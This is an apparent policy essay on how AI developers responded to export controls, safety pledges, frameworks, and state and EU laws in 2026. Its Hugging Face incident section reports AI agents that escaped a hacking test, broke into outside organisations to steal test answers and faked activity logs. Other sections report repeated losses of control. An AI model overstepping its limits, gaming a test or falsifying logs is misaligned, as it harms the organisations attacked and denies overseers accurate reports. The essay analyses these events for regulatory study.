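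The Commerce Department closed much of this gap on 19 November. Its export agency, BIS (2026), said the aim was to stop companies getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold equals roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the leading model of 2023. It applies to the combined total for linked data centres, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting a cluster between connected buildings. Chinese companies may still be able to rent smaller amounts from many unconnected sites, which would be awkward for training a large model but less so for serving customers.

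In the week of the announcement, Moonshot responded partly by abandoning a plan to use chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed people familiar with Moonshot who say that the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or longer, but only if the company loses all its overseas computing power. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence, so the full effect isn't visible yet.

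The chip rule probably didn't cause every delay described in the same report. Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, missed its November target for a new flagship model partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. The chip rule could now push the launch into 2027. Companies that can't get more chips also have a strong reason to make better use of the ones they have. In the meantime, Z.AI has released an improved version of a smaller model, which it says performs as well as models about three or four times the size.

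Moonshot has also been accused of concealment. In July a White House official said it had used banned chips to build its Kimi K3 model, according to Stan's *White House* (2026), though the head of Nvidia disagreed. In November Bloomberg obtained documents that appeared to show Moonshot renting 32 servers with banned Nvidia chips inside China. Moonshot disputes the documents (Stan, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*, 2026). Such servers normally hold eight chips each, so the deal would have involved about 256 chips. Even if the documents are genuine, the deal would be small compared with a $150 million contract.

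Developers can also switch to chips that American law doesn't control. DeepSeek, another leading Chinese company, says that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial traffic for one of its models. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) describes software for running finished models on either Huawei or Nvidia chips, so this isn't evidence that DeepSeek can train its best models without Nvidia. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, write that DeepSeek can't buy the computing power it needs, and expect it to rely mainly on Huawei's technology by 2028 or even 2027. They attribute this partly to pressure within China to build a domestic industry. That pressure might have existed without the controls, but it would probably have been weaker.

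Whether the controls lower catastrophic risk depends on how people use the delay. The delay could help if American developers felt less pressure to hurry and spent the time on safety. If they raced just as fast, slowing Moonshot would do little to reduce the danger from their own models. If the controls speed up China's chip industry, the United States will have less influence over Chinese AI in the 2030s than it has now.

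### What makes work more likely to move

Work is harder to move or hide when it depends on something scarce. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, and a large data centre is difficult to hide. A biologist needs much less equipment and can sometimes find the pathogen in nature. But scarcity also encourages people to develop substitutes, so a restriction on chips may work well for a few years and then weaken.

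People also have less reason to leave if they can continue their work legally under reasonable conditions. American biologists put up with the recombinant DNA guidelines and the select agent rules partly because both let them do most of what they wanted. A complete ban may be the right policy for work that no precaution could make safe, but the people who most want to do that work must then either give it up or evade the ban.

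What happens to restricted work depends largely on who wants the results. Academic scientists build careers by publishing, which shows everyone what they did. They also rely on funders and universities that can punish them, as Cline found. A government building weapons has no wish to publish and can pay its own scientists. AI companies fall between the two. They want customers to use their models, which exposes the finished product, but they can keep their training methods and unreleased systems secret.

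Similar rules elsewhere make moving less attractive, even if they aren't identical. In the worked example at the start, the rule still reduced risk unless the new places were more than two and a half times as dangerous as the old ones. Porton Down was well below that ratio, but a secret weapons programme that covers up its accidents could be far above it. A government that expects some work to leave can therefore reduce the risk by helping likely destinations raise their standards, even if it can't persuade them to adopt the restriction.

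## What AI developers have done under safety laws and pledges

American law forbids almost nothing that frontier AI companies do, so they have had little reason to move their work or hide it. Lawmakers have mostly told them to write down how they manage catastrophic risk, follow what they wrote, and report serious accidents. A company may respond by publishing new documents or by changing its practice, for example by starting to monitor AI systems. Outsiders can count the documents but see much less of the practice. They can only guess whether the documents or the changes in practice have made a catastrophe less likely, because frontier AI hasn't caused one yet.

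### The 2023 pledges

In 2023 the Biden administration persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight safety commitments, and Apple joined them a year later. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting unreleased models from theft, and reporting publicly on what the models could do. There was no penalty for breaking the commitments, and the White House created no way to check whether companies kept them.

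Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no criteria and searched each company's own publications for evidence that it met them. OpenAI met 25 of the 30 and Apple met four. The companies met an average of about 16, or 53%.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to run a model. Eleven of the 16 showed no evidence of meeting any of the three criteria. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI met about half of them.

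A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments was about publishing information, and a company has good reasons not to publish security details that could help thieves steal its files. Some signatories also develop few models of their own. A high score is only weak evidence that a company kept its promise, since it can describe a precaution well but carry it out badly.

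The pledge also explains only part of what the companies did. OpenAI had outside experts test GPT-4 for dangerous abilities months before it signed. The six highest-scoring companies were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, and they were large and under close public scrutiny. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges require companies to report what they changed because of the pledge.

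The pledge's wording also left gaps. The July 2023 version applied only to models more powerful than anything then on the market, so a company that trailed the leaders could release a new model that the pledge didn't cover. The version for companies that joined in September applied to any model more powerful than the company's own best.

### Safety frameworks and their exceptions

Many developers have also published safety frameworks, which set out the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the protections the company will add if a model has them. Anthropic published one in September 2023 and OpenAI followed that December, although American law did not require them to. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies voluntarily promised to publish such frameworks.

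At least one framework has changed what a company did. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra protections against theft of the model and against people seeking its help with biological weapons. Anthropic couldn't rule out that the model had reached the danger level at which its framework called for those protections. It might have added some of them anyway, but having made its plans public would have made them harder to skip.

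A company can also rewrite its framework. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause saying it might adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The clause has some logic, because one company's precautions achieve less if people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. But it lets the least careful company influence OpenAI's safeguards, and if several companies adopted such clauses, one reckless release could weaken safeguards across the industry.

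Anthropic went further in February 2026 and dropped its promise to stop training more powerful models if it couldn't make them safe enough. The company told Time magazine that such a promise made little sense if its competitors carried on. It also added regular public reports on risk, which made its documents more informative. Both revisions fit the racing models described earlier, in which a company is at a disadvantage if it alone is careful.

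### California's two bills

California tried to make such promises legally binding. State senator Scott Wiener's first bill, SB 1047, passed the legislature in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later, Newsom signed Wiener's narrower bill, SB 53. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry.

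| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 training operations and over $100 million in training costs | Over 10^26 training operations |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Outside audits | Every year | None |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
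| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| Largest penalties | 10% of the cost of the model's training computation for a first harmful violation, 30% for later ones | $1 million per violation |

Frontier developers with revenue above SB 53's $500 million threshold must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Smaller frontier developers don't need a framework, but they must still publish basic information about new models.

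SB 53 prohibits large developers from violating their own safety frameworks but allows them to weaken those frameworks. A developer that makes an important change must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training, and nothing in the law prevented this. The fines are also small for companies of this size. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.01% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $10 billion a year.

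Unlike the pledges, however, SB 53 makes it illegal for a developer to ignore its published policy, so an executive who wants to skip an expensive test now has to break the law or rewrite the policy in public. The law also protects employees who report certain dangers. These provisions could prevent quiet neglect even if the fines are trivial, but outsiders would see little sign of their success because developers that comply don't end up in court.

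### New York, Illinois and Washington

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* finds that their definitions, requirements and enforcement are nearly identical.

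The California, New York and Illinois laws differ mostly in how developers are checked. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office inside the state's financial regulator. Illinois, whose governor signed its law in July 2026, requires large developers to hire independent auditors, a provision that campaigners failed to get into the other two laws. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* notes that the audits don't begin until 2028. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, so nearly all the experience so far comes from California.

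*Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, reviewed state bills up to June 2026 and found that the strictest had failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. This makes the laws' effect hard to detect, because if they mostly require what companies already do, nearly all companies will comply and little will change. The laws may still matter later, if a company under pressure wants to drop these practices or a new competitor has never adopted them.

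The federal government has tried to limit state AI rules but has not replaced them. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* says that a December 2025 executive order threatening to withhold federal money led Colorado, Utah and Texas to repeal or narrow some AI legislation but didn't stop the three frontier laws. In June 2026 two members of Congress, one from each party, circulated a draft that would apply much of the three states' approach nationally. According to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), the states have prepared for federal standards by letting developers meet some state duties through compliance with substantially equivalent federal ones.

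### Which models the law covers

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a law applies to an AI model. For the first stage of training, engineers estimate the computation by multiplying the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) by the number of tokens (fragments of text) it learns from, then by six. A model with 500 billion parameters that trained on 30 trillion tokens would need

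6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 operations,

which is just below California's threshold of 10^26. To reach the threshold, a company would need about 32,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running for three months at 40% of their peak speed.

Lawmakers like this measure because a developer knows roughly how much computation it will use before training starts, but can test a model's abilities only after at least some training. However, the measure doesn't account for improvements in method. Critics of SB 1047 warned that a fixed threshold might catch routine models while missing smaller, efficiently trained ones with worrying abilities (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Newsom made a similar objection when he vetoed the bill, then signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold.

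Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below that threshold. Some of them must be small models that nobody expected the law to cover, so the relevant models here are those that advanced the frontier. According to backslashN, Anthropic clarified that its figures include the later stages of training. California's law counts those stages too, so any model that Anthropic counts as below the threshold is also below it under the law.

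Outsiders can't list the models that SB 53 covers, because companies usually keep their training computation secret. In a comment on backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov guessed that Anthropic's most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, exceed the threshold, and that Opus 5.5 probably does too, but that several earlier Opus models don't. If he is right, Anthropic is a frontier developer under the law and must have a framework, but the framework doesn't have to cover every capable model the company sells. OpenAI, Google and Meta easily exceed the revenue limit, but they have not published comparable figures for their models.

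IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site, reports further comments by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder. Since June, the company has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25 FLOPs. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because Anthropic thinks it trains models more efficiently. The company can't check this because it doesn't know its competitors' figures.

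A lower threshold would also become outdated. If, for example, better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year, an ability that required 10^26 operations when Newsom signed SB 53 would require fewer than 10^25 by late 2027. Legislators could keep lowering the threshold, but each reduction would subject more harmless models to the law. McCandlish also wants regulators to look at what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research. Both relate more directly to the danger than computation does, but they are harder to measure and easier to dispute.

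### The Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of some of its models when AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks without supervision, got onto the internet without permission. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, about 700 agents joined the attack, and agents faked some activity logs. Nobody died, but it was the kind of loss of control that supporters of SB 1047 had warned about and some opponents had called science fiction.

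OpenAI disclosed the attack in July. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports under SB 53, and one of its officials said at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack had not met the reporting threshold. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. They must also report harm from a catastrophe, and any case where a model deceives them in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. They don't have to report deception during a test designed to provoke it. Someone could argue that OpenAI should have reported the false logs because it had designed its test to measure hacking, not deception. But the state would still have had to show that the logs were evidence of a materially higher risk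 of catastrophe.

According to IT之家, McCandlish gave a different explanation, saying that the incident fell outside regulation because of reliance on the 10^26 threshold. If OpenAI's models were below the threshold, changing the definition of an incident would not by itself bring a similar attack under the law. But McCandlish works for a competitor, and OpenAI hasn't published the figures that would show whether its models were below the threshold.

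Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and was running for Congress at the time, told Mission Local that the bill would have covered the incident. The bill's text gives this claim some support. It defined reportable incidents more broadly, including cases where a model acted without a user's request and so increased the risk of catastrophic harm. But it used the same 10^26 threshold and added a minimum training cost, so if McCandlish's explanation is right, SB 1047 would probably not have covered the attack either.

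The bill's yearly audits might also have helped if they had covered internal testing and the company had acted on the findings. An auditor could have noticed before the attack that OpenAI's test environment was insecure. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, makes a version of this argument. It is plausible, but people with the right to inspect a system can still miss a change in its design, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX.

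#### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that the company wanted the law to require better cybersecurity and monitoring of models during training and testing. These proposals address the weakness the attack exposed, so they would do more than add paperwork.

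They might also help OpenAI commercially. The company said its new precautions had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a rival that didn't have to take them could move faster. DuPont was in a similar position once it faced limits on CFCs at home. The chief executive of another AI company told Quiroz-Gutierrez that smaller competitors might struggle with the expense. How much the new duties would protect OpenAI depends on which companies they cover. If they applied only to companies with revenue above $500 million, most start-ups would be exempt, and OpenAI's main rivals could afford to comply. The monitoring would be just as useful if OpenAI's motive were selfish.

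#### California sues

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, both much older than SB 53. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) describes the state's allegations that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight, misled the public about its safeguards, and gave investigators little beyond public material and redacted messages. The state also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

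No court has ruled on the lawsuit's claims. OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, told the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI company has found.

The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the total would be $200,000, much less than a single maximum fine under SB 53, though courts can count violations in other ways. The state also wants repayment of people's losses and an order to stop the unfair practices. The order could matter far more than the money if it changed how OpenAI tests its models.

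The case also complicates the comparison between the two bills. AI companies can face legal consequences for accidents that the safety law doesn't cover, so they already had some reason to be careful before SB 53, but that didn't prevent the attack.

### Why companies changed what they did

#### Disclosing accidents

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack although California didn't require it to. It probably did so in large part because Hugging Face could have announced the attack first, which would have made OpenAI look worse. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) records similar disclosures in the following weeks. Anthropic said its models had broken into three organisations during testing, and Meta reported one case. Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, but only after The Wall Street Journal asked about it.

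Other incidents took longer to become public. Australia's prime minister announced that an OpenAI agent had entered a government health statistics site in June, and complained that the company had taken too long to disclose it. Mission Local notes that Reuters linked OpenAI to another undisclosed incident, in which agents took over a German website. We would expect this pattern if companies disclosed mainly what they thought would come out anyway. An incident-reporting law would be most useful for accidents that journalists and victims don't notice, but SB 53 doesn't cover most of those.

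More disclosures don't show whether AI has become more dangerous or safer, for the same reason that more incident reports from French nuclear plants didn't mean worse safety. The lawsuit's figure of 80 losses of control at OpenAI comes without the total number of tests. Eighty would be alarming out of 100 tests but much less so out of ten million.

#### Pausing work

OpenAI paused some internal work on a model called Astra in August, after the model reached a critical level of hacking ability on the company's own scale. It later paused training of its most advanced models and delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. These are large changes, since judging by the models of competition discussed earlier, companies would probably be very reluctant to lose time in a race.

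The recent attack explains the pause in August much better than SB 53 does. OpenAI had just learned that its test systems could fail, its business customers had reason to worry about agents that hacked other companies, and Bonta was investigating. Legislators were also discussing stricter rules. A company that expects a new law may act early to influence its terms or to show that the law isn't needed, as DuPont seems to have done when it resumed work on substitutes for CFCs. SB 53 may have contributed to the pause, because a large developer must follow the framework it publishes, but a $1 million fine is negligible beside the cost of delaying a frontier model.

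Each of these motives could have led a company to pause when it did, so the timing doesn't show which ones mattered. No similar company had the same accident without facing regulators, because the leading American developers are subject to the same laws and see the same news coverage. The pauses are evidence against the idea that companies never slow down without a legal limit. But they followed a relatively harmless accident, and a catastrophe may come without one.

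If OpenAI used the pauses to fix the test systems and learn to supervise its agents better, its next model should be less dangerous than it would have been, but if it resumed a few weeks later without making these changes, the pauses only postponed the danger.

#### Letting outsiders in

OpenAI widened its internal monitoring after an outside review. Companies have also begun inviting outsiders to examine other parts of their work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much of the company's research AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations roughly the same access as its own risk staff, and to let them report incidents. Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that such evaluators could make it easier for rivals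 to slow down together.

No law requires this, so it is probably the clearest case of a change with another cause, such as a wish to reassure the public or persuade competitors to do the same. Anthropic's leaders have also called for slower development, and they may simply believe what they say about the danger.

But companies that invite reviewers can also limit them. OpenAI let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigate the Hugging Face attack. According to Mission Local, the review covered only 18 days, although OpenAI had noticed odd behaviour in May, and the reviewers agreed not to judge how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. METR could publish its broad conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence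 the evaluators had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, since a faster race might follow, but readers can't check METR's judgement without the evidence.

A law could solve part of this problem by letting a public agency see the confidential evidence. But SB 53 does not require outside audits, and for now companies mostly choose their own examiners. Ziosi notes that California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks must be and how to sort incident reports.

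### European enforcement

The European Union's AI Act has stronger penalties. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their sale, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, the threshold Anthropic now recommends for the United States. The Commission can also add models trained with less computation if their abilities justify it. European law therefore probably covers many of the Claude models that fall below California's threshold. Developers of systemic-risk models must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents.

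The reporting duty has a gap similar to California's. A "serious incident" generally means one that leads to death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, major disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the scope of this duty is unclear, so companies may report too little. OpenAI didn't report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software. It hasn't said whether it reported the intrusion in Australia. LawAI recommends reading the law more broadly and giving companies better reasons to report voluntarily.

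Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, over agents that escaped from tests and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, Europe's heavy fines would apply to products on the market but not to the tests in which these accidents happened. The Commission's powers are too new for it to have fined anyone, and if a company has improved its testing since August, the reason could be the Commission, the attack, or California's law.

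European rules may also have affected where companies release their models. The research centre GovAI found in *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026) that developers have sometimes released models later in Europe or not at all. The AI Act can't be the whole reason, because Britain isn't subject to it. A delay might protect Europeans from ordinary product faults, but it would do little against a catastrophe, because a pandemic started with the help of a model available only in America would still reach Europe.

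### The White House Accord

The six companies that signed the White House Accord are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. They are to have internal safety teams and outside auditors by 31 December, and the minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The accord is easier to check than the 2023 pledges because it commits each company to something specific, having an auditor on 1 January. But hiring an auditor changes little until the auditor has seen the company's systems, found something wrong and persuaded the company to fix it. The accord has no deadline for finishing the audits and no duty to publish them, so all six companies could meet both dates without making any model safer.

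The government might be able to put some pressure on the companies, since it buys AI services and can threaten to support a binding law. The companies also had their own reasons to sign. They did so about two months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, while Congress had a draft law to consider, and they may have preferred a voluntary agreement to a compulsory one. Illinois will also require companies with large frontier models to have independent auditors from 2028, whatever happens to the accord. If the companies hire good auditors this winter, the White House will have brought the audits forward by about a year.
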